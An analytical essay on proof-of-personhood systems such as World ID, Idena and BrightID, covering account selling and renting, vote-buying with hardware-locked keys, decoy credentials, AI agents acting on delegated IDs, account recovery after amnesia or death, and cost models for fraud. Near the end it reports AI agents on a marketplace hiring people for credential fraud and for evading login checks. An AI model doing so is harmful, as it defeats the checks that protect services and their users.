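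Worldcoin changed its in-person sign-up and replaced the fixed QR codes in its app with codes that change. Anyone can forward a picture of a fixed code, so a seller could stand in front of the Orb with the code of a buyer thousands of miles away. A changing code makes this harder, but it doesn't stop a seller from enrolling with their own phone and selling the phone afterwards.

### Keys that several parties control

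So far, a buyer has had to worry that the seller kept a copy of the key, but hardware can remove that worry. Many processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the computer's owner can't read or alter. A program inside it can create a key that no human sees, and then control who may use the key and for what. Cryptographers call such a key encumbered.

*Complete Knowledge* (Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem and gives the example of a voter, Alice, and a vote-buyer, Mallory. Alice's sealed program lets her use her account freely, except that if she votes, she must vote for Mallory's candidate, Bob. The hardware certifies which program is running, so Mallory can check the rule before paying. Idena's locked savings wouldn't have deterred this deal, because they depended on the seller being able to betray the buyer.

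An ordinary cryptographic proof that Alice knows her key wouldn't expose the deal either. It shows only that something with access to the key can produce the right answers, and the sealed program can do that for her while still preventing her from voting freely.

In *Liquefaction* (2024), Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues built a working wallet to disprove cryptocurrency systems' assumption that each key has one controller. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) describes another, made for buying votes in DAOs, online organisations whose members vote on a cryptocurrency ledger. The researchers published its code because they thought the immediate danger was limited. In most DAOs, a few members already hold so much of the power that buying votes from the rest would achieve little.

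As a remedy, Kelkar and colleagues propose a proof of "complete knowledge", meaning that the holder can use the key for any purpose. The proof has to show that the entire key has appeared outside the sealed hardware, or could have. For example, a phone's sealed chip might certify that it has shown the whole key to its user. After one such proof, a vote-buyer can never be sure of having sole control of the key, because a copy may exist. But a service would have to require a proof for every key, including any replacement, and trust the makers of the phones.

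The proof also shows only that somebody has the key without restrictions, not that this is the person who enrolled, which matters most for personhood. Ohlhaver and colleagues point out that a puppeteer who created the keys and kept them would have complete knowledge of every one.

### What a vote is worth to each side

People rent out their accounts when the accounts are worth more to somebody else than to them. Suppose an account pays $20 a month. Nobody will offer the holder more than $20 a month for it, so if she knows about the payment and can easily collect it, she has no reason to rent the account out. Idena's puppeteers profited because many people didn't know about the payments or couldn't collect them.

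Votes are different. Suppose 10,000 members of an online fund are deciding whether to give one applicant $1 million. Six thousand vote, 3,200 against and 2,800 in favour. The applicant can win by renting 401 accounts from members who weren't going to vote, and would still profit at any rent below about $2,490 each. If the grant passes, a typical member loses a $100 share of the fund. Even with a 1% chance of casting the deciding vote, about the most she could hope for among 6,000 voters, her vote is worth about $1 to her. At $5 each, the accounts would cost $2,005, and both sides would expect to gain from the deal.

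This deal harms the 9,599 other members. No check on Alice's eyes or face will detect it, because she is a real person with one account who has agreed to everything.

Two people can also trade votes without money. The founder of BrightID, a social network for proving uniqueness, describes Alice and Jane, who each receive votes in six organisations but each care about a different three. They swap the votes they don't want. Every vote still comes from a real person's credential, but each woman now votes twice in the organisations she cares about.

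### Repeated checks

The most obvious defence is to keep checking that the person who enrolled is still the one using the account. In September 2024, Worldcoin began a trial of Face Auth, the selfie comparison in its app. Haig reported in *Worldcoin Pilots 'Face Auth' Account Verification To Prevent Fraud* that it was meant to reduce the sale and theft of World IDs.

A buyer in Shanghai or a thief can't pass for the Cambodian seller without fooling the phone. The whole check runs on the user's own device, a feature Worldcoin (2024) promoted. This protects the user's privacy, but a buyer owns the device that runs the check. The company conceded in its white paper, as quoted by Ohlhaver and colleagues, that "there is no absolute assurance" that the phone is running the right code or that its camera is showing a real scene.

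Repeated checks do little to prevent account renting. The renter has to keep the holder available, but this is cheap. At Indonesia's median wage, paying the holder for a 30-second selfie costs 0.6 cents. Idena rechecked everybody at least every three weeks, and its puppeteers paid people to come back.

More frequent checks give a renter less time to use a credential. If the holder returns to an Orb once a year, a renter can use it for the other 364 days. According to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication but some aren't buying it*, World's Deep Face shortens the gap to minutes by letting people prove with a face check during a call that they aren't a synthetic video. That suits a call, where the person has to be there anyway, but in a vote the holder can pass the check and then vote as the renter has asked.

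### Penalties and re-enrolment

Idena's locked savings penalize trusting the wrong person with an account's key, because whoever moves first can take all of the money. At the median reward of $14, an account locked away $2.80 per session, or $70 after 25 sessions if the coin's price held steady. The penalty protects an honest holder from buyers as long as the holder still has the key. If only the puppeteer has it, the puppeteer controls the $70, and the person who solved the puzzles cannot threaten to take it. A voting design that Vitalik Buterin proposed in 2019 uses a deposit in the same way, since anyone with a voter's key can steal the deposit and remove the voter from the list.

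Re-enrolment lets the holder cancel a credential that she has sold or lost to a thief. BrightID's founder explains that someone could sell an account, ask the people who vouched for her to verify a new one, and leave the buyer with nothing. In CLR.fund, a service that uses BrightID, verifications expire just before each voting round, so the buyer would lose the account by the next round at the latest. A buyer who expects this will pay only for the time before the seller is likely to re-enrol.

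In March 2023, Worldcoin described a second Orb scan as a way to reclaim a World ID and so discourage sales. Ohlhaver and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, the company still hadn't introduced it in December, seven months after the reports of IDs selling for $30. World ID 4.0, released in April 2026, replaced a credential tied to one device with an account that supports several devices, new keys and recovery, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. A holder can therefore replace a stolen key, but so can a buyer who has controlled the account from the start. Recovery can deter such sales only if a scan of the seller's eyes overrides the buyer's key.

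That rule has its own risk, because a thief with a good enough copy of someone's irises could take over that person's account repeatedly. BrightID's founder asks whether a new scan should always cancel the old one, and whether World would need some kind of court to settle disputes. In a vouching network, people who know the holder can decide, but a system that keeps no names or pictures has nobody to consult.

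Buterin also admitted that re-enrolment doesn't stop people from renting out their accounts. A renter who needs the account for one afternoon will have finished before anyone cancels it. BrightID's founder would instead limit how many services each person can use, so that nobody has spare access to rent out.

### Decoy credentials

Someone who is afraid to refuse needs a way to appear to obey. The false tokens printed by the booth machine at Ford's pseudonym parties provide one. An attendee can tell which token is real from the order in which they were printed, but can't prove it to anyone else.

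Let K = Gˣ be a public number that represents her place on the official list, where x is a secret the machine needs to make a genuine token. For the real token, the machine first prints A = Gᵃ, where a is a random number. She then picks a random number c, for example by choosing a sealed envelope, and the machine prints r = a + c × x. Anyone can check that Gʳ = A × Kᶜ. The machine had to print A before it received c, so it could hardly have computed a correct r without x. She can therefore be confident that the token is genuine.

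For a decoy, the voter gives the machine the challenge c first. The machine then picks any r and works backwards to A = Gʳ / Kᶜ, so the three numbers on the decoy slip pass the same check as those on the real one, even though the machine never used x. She knows which slip is real because she saw the order in which the machine printed the numbers, but a husband or vote-buyer who examines the slips later can't tell. If she gives him a decoy and he votes with it, the system leaves that vote out of the count without any notice.

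This defence works only if she is alone in the booth and remembers which slip is which. In this simple version the machine also has x, so a rigged machine could vote in her place. Decoys also fail if the buyer can see the result of using one. If a credential is supposed to bring in $20 a month, a buyer will know by the end of the month whether it is real. A buyer would find out even sooner from a website account that never opens.

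Decoys may not put off a determined vote-buyer. If three quarters of the people who sell an applicant a slip hand over a decoy, the applicant needs 1,604 slips to get 401 real votes. At $5 each, they cost $8,020, which is still small compared with a $1 million grant. But the applicant can't confirm in advance how many slips are real, and approaching four times as many people makes it more likely that somebody will report the scheme.

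### Lending a credential to an AI agent

In 2026, World began to offer a legitimate way for people to let software use their credentials. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes a toolkit that lets a verified person delegate a World ID to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as shopping or booking on its own. World calls such a program a "human-backed agent".

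AgentLair (2026), a small email service for agents, explains how this works in practice. An agent's request comes with a signed proof from its digital wallet. The service looks the wallet up in a register called AgentBook, which links the wallet to an anonymous number for the human behind the agent. This confirms that a unique person authorised the agent without revealing who. Every agent can send a limited number of emails free, and AgentLair charges one cent for each email after that. An agent with a verified human behind it gets three more free emails.

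A service can use the register to find a number for the person, not just for the program, so it can give someone with a thousand agents the same allowance as someone with one. The limit per person therefore holds even though no human is present when the agent acts. This also leaves little to gain from renting, since the three extra emails are worth three cents.

A later version of AgentKit works with widely used agents such as Claude Code and Codex. According to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans*, the user connects a World ID, generates an API key, and links the agent. An API key is a password for software, and generally anyone with a copy can use it. Singal (2026) reported in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that in October World began offering banks a package that combines liveness checks, credentials and agent verification.

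Suppose Ana asks her agent to buy a concert ticket at a site that allows one per person. A ticket tout pays Ben $5 to authorise the tout's agent for the same sale. Each agent has a real, unique human who agreed to its use, and each sends the site a valid proof. Ana chose the purchase and will go to the concert, while Ben is selling his right to buy a ticket. The proofs don't show this difference, so the site has to treat the two agents alike, just as nobody could tell from Idena's ledger whether a pool was friendly or run by a puppeteer.

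Limiting an agent's control over an account helps somewhat, because a faulty or hijacked agent can then do less damage. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways for blockchain accounts to grant an agent partial control, such as an expiring key, a spending cap, or a permission that lasts a set time. Most of the standards for doing this are unfinished, and only two of the 13 aimed directly at AI agents are final.

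But the same limits make it safer to rent out an account. Ben might hesitate to give a stranger full control of an account that holds his savings and his vote. He would worry much less about a permission that covers one ticket sale and expires at midnight. A service that needs the holder's own decision, such as an election, could refuse all agents and require a live face check with each vote. Ben could still pass that check himself and then vote as the tout had paid him to.

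## Restoring and closing accounts: amnesia, coma and death

Someone who rents an account has the key but isn't the person who enrolled. The person who enrolled can also lose the key, for example by losing her phone. She then can't sign anything, and she loses the account permanently unless the issuer accepts some other evidence that she is the holder. Somebody else may be able to produce the same evidence. If the issuer accepts her mother's maiden name, for example, her brother can take the account.

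Suppose there are four ways to recover an account, each of which works for 90% of rightful holders and 1% of thieves. If the four are independent and any one is enough, 99.99% of holders get back in, but so do 3.9% of thieves. If the issuer requires two, 99.6% of holders and 0.06% of thieves get in. But the four are rarely independent. A house fire can destroy a phone, a passport and a written password at once. A husband may know the answers to his wife's security questions and where she keeps her passport, and he can hold a phone to her face while she sleeps.

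An issuer can also announce the request and wait, say, 30 days, during which anyone with the old key can cancel it. This protects a holder who still has her key and reads her messages. But a thief who has stolen the real holder's phone can cancel her request.

| Way back in | Whom it shuts out | Whom else it may let in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory: passwords, personal questions | People with amnesia or dementia | Relatives, or anyone who has read the answers |
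| Body: a new scan | People who have lost the eye or finger they enrolled | Someone with a good copy, or with power over the holder |
| Documents | People who have no papers or can't say whose to ask for | Someone with forged or borrowed papers |
| Friends who vouch | People who live alone and unknown | Friends who collude, or who are mistaken |

A new scan also requires equipment. WIRED's *Facial Verification Won't Fight Fraud* warned that face checks by smartphone could shut many poorer and older Americans out of government services because they have no phone with a camera. Recovery through friends doesn't require a scan. If a holder names five friends and any three can approve a new key, she can still recover her account if she loses touch with two of them or two turn against her, and those two cannot take it over by themselves.

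*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* holds that anyone not permanently incapacitated should be able to rebuild their digital personhood "from scratch", even after losing all documents, assets and memory. Pseudonym parties come close to meeting this standard. Their tokens expire, so someone who has lost everything can get a new one at the next party and vote again, as long as she is a human with no other current token. But she doesn't get back her old account or its savings and reputation. To recover those, she would have to show that she is the same human who earned them.

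A system with permanent credentials and a search for duplicates can leave someone who loses her key without a usable account. Her eyes match an existing record, so the system refuses her a new account, and she can't use the old one without the key. A US government agency kept a man in this position for years.

### The man behind the Burger King

In August 2004, an employee of a Burger King in Richmond Hill, Georgia, found a naked man unconscious by the dumpsters. According to The New Republic's *The Last Unknown Man*, he knew who was president but not his own name. The hospital admitted him as "Burger King Doe", and he later called himself Benjaman Kyle.

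The FBI compared his fingerprints with 113 million sets and his DNA with seven million samples. Officials in Georgia, Colorado and Indiana ran his face against driving licence photographs. A Georgia police trainer and a friend spent a year going through 350 files on missing people who resembled him. More than four million people watched a television programme about him in 2008, and hundreds sent tips, but none of these efforts identified him.

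A search of records can only find someone who is in them. His family had reported him missing in 1976, but police soon traced him to Colorado, so they presumably closed the case. Photographs only help if somebody recognizes the face, and he had lived alone with few friends.

The tips also showed how people can vouch in good faith for the wrong man. One missing man seemed plausible because his name really was Kyle and his age and height were about right. But Identifinders, a genealogy firm, noted that he had once broken a ring finger and lacked Benjaman's scars. One woman wrote that Benjaman was her father. When a paternity test came back negative, she said her father's brain was now in Benjaman's body.

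Meanwhile, he couldn't work legally without a Social Security number. The Social Security Administration refused to give him a new one because it assumed that he already had one. He did, but it was under a name he didn't know, so the rule against having two numbers left him without one he could use. He couldn't get food stamps, and a homeless shelter in Jacksonville turned him away.

His relatives' DNA finally identified him. Colleen Fitzpatrick, a genetic genealogist, sent a sample of his DNA to a company that tells customers which other customers share their ancestors. The matches pointed to a family named Powell in the western Carolinas. She traced Powells for more than a year, until he cut off contact with her and another genealogist, CeCe Moore, took over. In 2015 a member of the family collected samples from distant cousins at a reunion, and one of Moore's volunteers noticed a mistake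 in the family tree. The correct relative had died in Indiana, where a 1967 school yearbook from Lafayette had a picture of a teenager whose smile and jaw resembled his. His name was William Burgess Powell, and his one firm memory about himself, that he was born exactly ten years before Michael Jackson, was correct.

This method can find people who have never enrolled anywhere if their cousins have, so it is a powerful way to recover accounts but also a threat to any system that promises anonymity.

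He did not get identity papers as soon as he learned his name. The Los Angeles Times' *Man learns his true identity after having amnesia for 11 years* (2015) reported that IDignity, a charity in Orlando, spent more than two years helping him assemble documents. The names on such papers have to match exactly, and he hadn't used his in over a decade. He got a Florida identity card, which cost $31.50.

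Some people have always doubted Powell's amnesia, but DNA identified him whether or not it was real. The first doctor to suspect a trick noted that he remembered public events well, but a neuropsychologist later diagnosed amnesia caused by trauma. Daniel Schacter, a memory researcher at Harvard, told The New Republic that no reliable test can distinguish this condition from faking. In 2026, Fox News reported that the makers of a television series about Powell had concluded that he was hiding from something. He has maintained that he lost his memory, and no public evidence links him to any serious crime.

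### Patients who would fail the questions

The amnesia of Clive Wearing, an English musicologist, is much harder to doubt. In 1985 a brain infection left him with a memory span of seconds and erased nearly all his earlier memories. *The Abyss* (Sacks, 2007) describes a visit twenty years later. Wearing said he had never been to Venice, though his wife, Deborah, said they had gone several times. She has written that he could not remember her name. He would presumably fail every security question, and he might forget a six-digit code from a text message before he finished typing it.

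Yet he threw his arms around Deborah as soon as she came in. He denied ever having played Bach's preludes, then played one and said, "I remember this one." Deborah could recognise him without a password. Powell, by contrast, could give his date of birth but had nobody to confirm it.

*Subjective experience of 'Stream of Consciousness Impairment' in three patients* (Servais, Gérard and colleagues, 2026) describes three people who, like Wearing, repeatedly feel that they have just woken up. One, a man of 50, spoke normally but couldn't give his address or his sons' ages. *New Learning of Music after Bilateral Medial Temporal Lobe Damage* describes L.S.J., who had been married for ten years but seemed unsure whether she had ever had a husband.

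K.C., a patient in *Memory as Social Glue*, might be able to answer the security questions used to restore an account. Since a motorcycle accident in 1981, he has been unable to relive any event from his life, but he has kept much of his factual knowledge about himself from before the crash. He could perhaps say which school he went to without remembering a single day there. Someone who has read his file would know such facts too.

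### Locke's theory and the recovery rule

Wearing is the same human being who fell ill in 1985, but by John Locke's account that does not settle whether he is the same person. Locke argued in 1694 that being the same man means having the same living body, while being the same person means having the same consciousness, which extends back only to the thoughts and actions one can remember as one's own.

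Thomas Reid replied in 1785 with the story of a boy whose schoolmaster flogs him for robbing an orchard. As a young officer, he captures an enemy flag and still remembers the flogging. As an old general, he remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. On Locke's theory, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, so the general is the same person as the boy. But the theory also implies that they are different people, because the general can't remember being the boy.

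Modern defenders require a chain of memories instead of direct memory. The general is the same person as the boy because he remembers a time when he still remembered the orchard. In 1984, Derek Parfit also counted other links, such as intentions, beliefs and character. He thought nobody could say precisely how many links are enough, but that half the number that normally connect one day to the next would do.

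The chain connects the general to his earlier self, but dense amnesia can break it. Powell lost nearly all his personal memories but kept his tastes and a detailed knowledge of restaurant equipment, so Parfit's version leaves open whether he is the same person. In *Artificial Intelligence and Personal Identity*, Pruss tests our intuitions by imagining that somebody erased your memory and then tortured the person who was left. The pain would be yours if identity follows the body or brain, but you would have no selfish reason to fear it if identity follows memory. Pruss leans toward the view that identity depends on a soul, which stays as long as the body lives.

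Anyone who writes a recovery rule takes a side in this dispute, usually without noticing. An issuer that scans the eyes again identifies a person by their body. Friends mostly do the same, since they go by face and voice. Officials who reissue papers rely on a chain of records that begins with one baby. Security questions test whether someone has certain information, which isn't a theory of identity. They may look like Locke's theory, but K.C. could answer some of them without remembering anything in Locke's sense.

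Under a strict memory rule, an issuer would close Wearing's account and open another for the man who left the hospital. American officials treated Powell as the same man despite his amnesia. After he was identified, he lived on Social Security under his original number, though he remembered the Colorado restaurant where he had once cooked only for its bad service. Before anyone knew his name, he had told a friend that even if they found it, "I'm probably going to feel like Benjaman Kyle." Locke would not have been surprised by the officials' choice. He accepted that courts punish people for what they did while drunk and can't remember, because courts can't tell real forgetting from fake.

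### Alive but unable to act

A woman in a coma is one living human, and a fair count includes her once. She may be aware, as some unresponsive patients are, but she can't enter a password or choose a candidate.

The law has two main ways to let somebody act for her. She can name an agent through a power of attorney while she can still make decisions. An ordinary power ends when she loses that ability, so she needs a durable power of attorney in American states or a lasting one in England. If she never signed one, a court can appoint a guardian, sometimes only for certain decisions, such as those about money.

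Both arrangements deliberately break the rule of one controller per human. If her daughter becomes her guardian, the daughter controls two accounts. A service that checks only signatures can't distinguish this from Idena's puppeteers, who also held other people's keys. The difference is a court order or a signed deed, so the service needs another oracle to report whether the document exists, what it covers and when it ends. A corrupt guardian is hard to catch because the person with the most reason to complain is unable to do so.

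A system can at least limit the damage by separating an account's powers. In English law, an attorney may collect a pension for someone who can no longer make decisions, but the Mental Capacity Act 2005 doesn't allow anyone to make voting decisions for them. An online system could likewise issue a daughter a credential that lets her collect her mother's monthly payment but not cast her mother's vote.

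Ford would let permanent incapacity end digital personhood, but a doctor can only predict that a coma will be permanent. Some holders arrange for their accounts to pass to heirs after a period of inactivity, but inactivity doesn't prove that a holder will never return. A six-month limit would have transferred the account of Caleb, the paralysed teenager who began to move again after about nine months. An expiring token does less harm, because a patient who misses a few renewals can resume them when she wakes. If tokens pay $20 a month, she would lose $180 over nine months in hospital.

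### Learning that someone has died

To register a death, somebody has to connect a body with a name. Usually a doctor certifies the death, a relative reports it, and the registrar informs other offices. In England and Wales the family normally has five days to register the death.

Sometimes nobody can connect a dead person to their account. The New Republic, citing the US Justice Department, reports that thousands of people die alone and unidentified each year. If Powell had died beside the dumpsters, officials in Georgia would have had an unidentified body, and his Social Security record would have stayed open. Closing the record for inactivity would not have been safe either. Although Powell was alive, it showed no earnings between 1983 and 2004, and his brother had come to believe he was dead.

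Relatives can also hide a death. In 2010, according to press reports, officials looking for a Tokyo man who was supposedly 111 found that he had died about 30 years earlier, while his family went on collecting pension money. Large registers also accumulate entries for dead people without any fraud. In 2015, auditors found about 6.5 million American Social Security numbers with no recorded death, although their holders would have been at least 112. Almost nobody was drawing benefits under these numbers.

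A living person can also use a dead person's identity to get a second account. *Identity Theft from 1965 Uncovered through Face Recognition* (Schneier, 2023) quotes a report on Napoleon Gonzalez of Maine, who took the identity of a brother who had died in infancy a quarter-century earlier. Law enforcement officials said he drew Social Security benefits under both names and obtained multiple passports. The fraud came to light after 2020, when software found his face on two state identity cards with different names. A check for reused names would have missed him.

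Accounts left open after their holders die gradually distort a system's count of people. Suppose a system has a million living holders, of whom 0.8% die each year and newcomers replace them. If it never closes an account, after ten years it has 80,000 accounts whose holders are dead. A rule that half of all accounts must vote then requires 54% of the living to take part. If the system pays each account $20 a month, $19.2 million a year goes to dead people's accounts, and anyone who has their keys can spend it or cast their votes.

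Storing only iris codes protects members' privacy but makes their accounts difficult to close when they die. The system can't check members against death registers, as it could if it knew their names, because a death certificate doesn't include an iris code.

Requiring holders to renew their accounts in person avoids the need for names. If everyone renews once a year on a date of their own, an account outlives its holder by six months on average, so about 4,000 of the million would belong to the dead at any time. An heir could renew a dead person's account only if the scanner accepted the body. Renewal also closes the accounts of living people who are ill, in prison or forgetful. They can come back and object, so an issuer can reasonably close accounts on weak evidence if it can recognise holders who return.

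## Deciding how much proof is enough

Every step from enrolment to the closing of an account lets some errors through, so the people who run a system have to decide how many they can accept. The best reply to the claim that nobody can verify a unique human is that most uses need only a limit on the number of fake accounts, or on the harm each one can do, not proof about any particular account. Advertisers kept buying space from Meta even though it estimated, in a company filing for 2023 that Porcelli cites, that about 10% of its monthly active users were duplicate accounts and about 4% were false ones.

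### A limit on visits

Porcelli's Clear Human Web is a design for such a limit. Participating websites admit only browsers that a person has vouched for, and the system caps how often one person can appear on a site. It relies on the identity record that EU states must offer in a digital wallet by December 2026. Only registered organisations may request the record from a wallet. If websites requested it directly, each would have to register, and they could recognise the same record across sites. Porcelli therefore puts one registered issuer between the wallet and the websites.

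1. Once per period, say a month, the user's browser asks the issuer for tokens. The issuer asks the wallet to show the identity record without the name or any other detail.
2. The wallet sends the signed record, a proof that the user's device holds the record's key, and a pseudonym that it has made for this issuer.
3. The issuer checks the record and signs k tokens without seeing them. It keeps only the pseudonym and a count of the refills.
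4. When the user opens a website, the site requests a token from one of the issuers that its operators accept, and the browser sends one.
5. The site's software checks the signature, rejects any token it has received before, and opens a session in which the user can read many pages.
6. At the end of the month, the issuer changes its key and the leftover tokens expire.

The issuer can sign tokens it hasn't seen with a blind signature, which David Chaum invented in the 1980s for digital payments. In simplified form, the issuer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. Raising a number to the power e and then to the power d returns the original number, ignoring multiples of n. The browser picks a random token m and a random mask r, and sends m × rᵉ. The issuer raises this to the power d, which gives mᵈ × r. The browser divides by r to get mᵈ, a valid signature on m. With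 the toy values n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a token of 5 and a mask of 2, the issuer receives 7 and returns 28. The browser halves that to get 14, and anyone can check that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5, the token, when divided by 33.

Because the issuer never saw m, it can't recognise the token later, even with the website's help. The website's operators learn only that an issuer they accept has signed the token.

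Let kᵢ be the number of tokens that issuer i gives each pseudonym per period. If N is the number of visitors one person can pass as on a site in that period, then

N ≤ k₁ + k₂ + …

where the sum covers every issuer the site accepts. If a site accepts three issuers and each gives out 100 tokens a month, nobody can open more than 300 sessions there in a month.

In practice the quotas have to be generous, because the issuer can't see where people use their tokens. Someone who visits 40 sites a day needs 1,200 tokens a month, and a cheat with the same quota can use all 1,200 on one site. If that site allows 300 pages per session, the cheat can copy 360,000 pages a month. That limit may satisfy a publisher who wants to stop programs from copying millions of pages, but it would be useless for counting readers.

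The limit also depends on every accepted issuer being honest. An issuer that signs tokens without checking anyone breaks the limit on every site that accepts it, until somebody removes it from the list of approved issuers. Porcelli leaves open who should maintain that list.

The other condition is that each person has only one pseudonym at each issuer, and today's wallets don't enforce this. The current EU design requires wallets to let a user hold several pseudonyms with the same organisation and delete them at will. Anyone who makes a new pseudonym and shows the record again gets another k tokens. If that takes 20 seconds and k is 1,200, one person can collect 216,000 tokens an hour. A person may also have more than one wallet, each with its own pseudonyms.

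The issuer could instead count refills by identity record, since it sees the record each time. But this would require the record to be recognisable, which the design otherwise tries to avoid. It would also stop working if wallets began showing each copy of the record only once, a change EU officials have discussed.

Porcelli's ideal version needs no issuer or tokens. The wallet would prove in zero knowledge that it holds a record and would produce one marker per site per period, so each person would count as exactly one visitor. The parts have been designed, but no wallet supports them yet. For now, the design can show that someone with a European identity record vouched for a visit, but it puts no firm limit on how many visitors that person can count as.

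### The cost of keeping a thousand accounts

Even a firm limit per person makes cheating more expensive without preventing it, because a cheat can recruit more people. Two 2026 papers examine how the cost grows. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) defines C(s, T) as the least a cheat can spend to keep the influence of s participants for T periods.

Money and computer hardware offer weak protection by this measure. Their owner can divide them among accounts, move them between accounts, and reuse them in the next period, and the accounts' influence adds up. Maleki and colleagues prove that with any such resource, the cost per account per period shrinks towards zero as s and T grow, as long as the cost of coordinating the accounts doesn't grow too fast. If each account needs a refundable deposit of $50, then 1,000 accounts require $50,000, whether the cheat keeps them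 for a month or for ten years.

The result is different if every account must supply a resource again in each period and can't share it with other accounts. If each account needs at least r per period, then C(s, T) ≥ r × s × T. At 10 cents a day each, 1,000 accounts cost $100 a day, and the total exceeds the deposit after 500 days.

The proof counts only new spending, so it treats the deposit as free after the first day. But a cheat who locks up $50,000 that could earn 5% loses $2,500 in income each year. The deposit's cost therefore grows with time, though much more slowly than that of the daily charge, which comes to $36,500 a year.

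Maleki and colleagues put World ID in the more protective class, but they acknowledge that human effort belongs there only if people can't resell their credentials, hire others to do the work or automate it. Yet in *Sustained Participation as a Security Resource*, they point out that someone who has acquired a batch of personhood credentials can keep them at no further cost. This second description fits the black market of 2023 better. A thousand World IDs at $30 each would have cost $30,000, and nothing more unless World checked the holders again.

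Maleki and colleagues' remedy is to repeat timed challenges, so that keeping s accounts for T periods takes at least s × T/τ units of work. A unit is one worker, device or AI session for one period, and τ is the most accounts one unit can answer for. To convert this into a minimum cost in money, they must also assume that every unit costs at least some fixed amount, with no bulk discounts.

One of their examples, a daily login from a separate phone for each account, shows how much depends on this assumption. A thousand accounts use 365,000 phone-days a year, but a cheat can buy the thousand phones once, so the expense looks more like the deposit than the daily charge. The value of τ is also uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-4o could answer 12 short reasoning challenges before the deadline at its average speed, and 22 at the speed of its fastest tenth of responses. The challenges test whoever is using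 the key, so its holder can hand the work to an employee or a program.

A designer can use the basic idea without the proofs by estimating the monthly cost of keeping one account and comparing it with what a cheater could earn from that account.

### Several partial identities

Enforcing exactly one account per person can do harm even when it works perfectly. In *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025), Vitalik Buterin observes that people today can easily get about five Google accounts and use the spare ones to keep parts of their lives separate. If every service allowed only one account per person, most people would have to do everything on each service under one name, even if zero-knowledge proofs hid their legal identity.

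A government or employer could also force someone to reveal the secret behind the credential, which would expose all of that person's accounts. A fixed allowance of five identities wouldn't help much, because they would know to ask for all five. Buterin suggests that services could take part in generating each account's marker, so that nobody could prove which accounts were theirs without the service's cooperation. This would make such demands harder to enforce but wouldn't rule them out.

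He also rejects the simplest alternative, charging for accounts. Equal payments are meant to reach people who may have no money to pay the charge, and in votes a charge favours the rich. In his model, someone with N times the resources has N times the votes and N times as much to gain from winning, so the votes are worth N² times as much to them. The ideal price of N identities would therefore be proportional to N². If one identity cost $1, ten would cost $100 and a thousand would cost $1 million.

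Nobody can charge that price without knowing which identities belong to the same person, which is the original problem. A cheat could also pay a thousand people to buy one identity each, and the total price would fall from $1 million to $1,000 plus their fees. Buterin accepts that the ideal is hard to reach and suggests approximating it by accepting many kinds of evidence, such as passports, phone numbers, biometric credentials and vouching by friends. Most people can get two or three of these easily, and each further one takes more effort. Someone whose eyes are too damaged for an iris scan probably has a passport, and a stateless person may have friends who can vouch for them.

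In 2023 he had argued that no single method was ideal and that systems should combine several. By 2025 he thought the biggest danger was a universal system that succeeds. If one kind of identity approached 100% of the market, services could demand it alone, and people would lose the protection of having several. But letting people have several identities gives up the limit of one account per person. That may be harmless on a discussion site, though it would be unacceptable in an election.

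A service can give applicants more rights as they provide more evidence, rather than simply admitting or refusing them. Suppose it receives 1,000 applications, 200 of them fake. A phone check passes 95% of the real applicants and 30% of the fakes, which leaves 760 real people and 60 fakes. An independent document check then passes 90% of the remaining real applicants and 5% of the remaining fakes, which leaves 684 real people and 3 fakes. The document check removes 57 fakes but also 76 real people. The service could let all 820 who passed the phone check post a few comments a day, and pay money only to the 687 who passed both.

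### An error budget

The errors at different stages can be combined into a rough estimate. Suppose a system has a million accounts. Of these, 1% were fake at enrolment, 0.5% are second accounts belonging to someone already enrolled, and the holders of 5% have rented them out. If these errors are independent, the number of sound accounts is

1,000,000 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.95 ≈ 936,000

The other 64,000 are unsound. Assuming the errors are independent makes little difference here. The number of sound accounts would be 935,000 if the errors never overlapped and 950,000 if every fake or duplicate account were also rented.

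The renting rate matters far more:

| Accounts rented out | Sound accounts | Unsound accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 985,000 | 15,000 |
| 1% | 975,000 | 25,000 |
| 5% | 936,000 | 64,000 |
| 20% | 788,000 | 212,000 |
| 40% | 591,000 | 409,000 |

If the renting rate starts at 5%, an issuer would gain about 14,000 sound accounts by eliminating every fake and duplicate, but about 25,000 by halving the renting rate.

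Nobody can measure well what share of accounts have been sold or rented. The "few hundred" sales that Worldcoin admitted in 2023 were about 0.02% of its sign-ups, while Idena's largest pools controlled at least about 40% of its accounts. A random audit wouldn't detect renting, because people who had rented out their accounts could still turn up for it. An issuer that posed as a buyer would learn the price of an account, but not how many people had sold at that price. Porcelli cites research by Mehta, who found an online marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that include credential fraud and getting around login checks, at a median of $25. This suggests that willing sellers aren't hard to find.

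### Comments, payments and votes

Whether 64,000 unsound accounts in a million are too many depends on what the accounts can do.

Suppose a site allows each account five comments a day, and a spammer can rent an account for $5 a month. Each of the month's 150 comments then costs the spammer about 3.3 cents. If a spam comment earns 1 cent, renting loses money, however many people are willing to rent out their accounts. Without the daily limit, the spammer could post thousands of comments from one account and make a profit. The daily limit is enough to stop ordinary spam, but not a political campaign that values each comment at more than 3.3 cents, since 100,000 comments would cost only about $3,300. To enforce the limit, the site also has to recognise returning accounts, and the current version of the Clear Human Web can't do that. Porcelli says that comments and votes would need the per-site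 marker of the ideal version.

When every account receives the same payment, fake and rented accounts do different kinds of damage. If the million accounts receive $20 each a month, the 14,950 fakes and duplicates cost the fund about $299,000 of its $20 million, or 1.5%. Better checks at enrolment could save at most that much, so they aren't worth more than about 30 cents per account per month. Renting doesn't increase the fund's spending, because each rented account belongs to a real person who is entitled to $20. But about $985,000 a month goes first to other people, who may pass on only a small part of it to the owners. Telling owners what their accounts are worth and making the money easy to collect would probably help them more than another scan.

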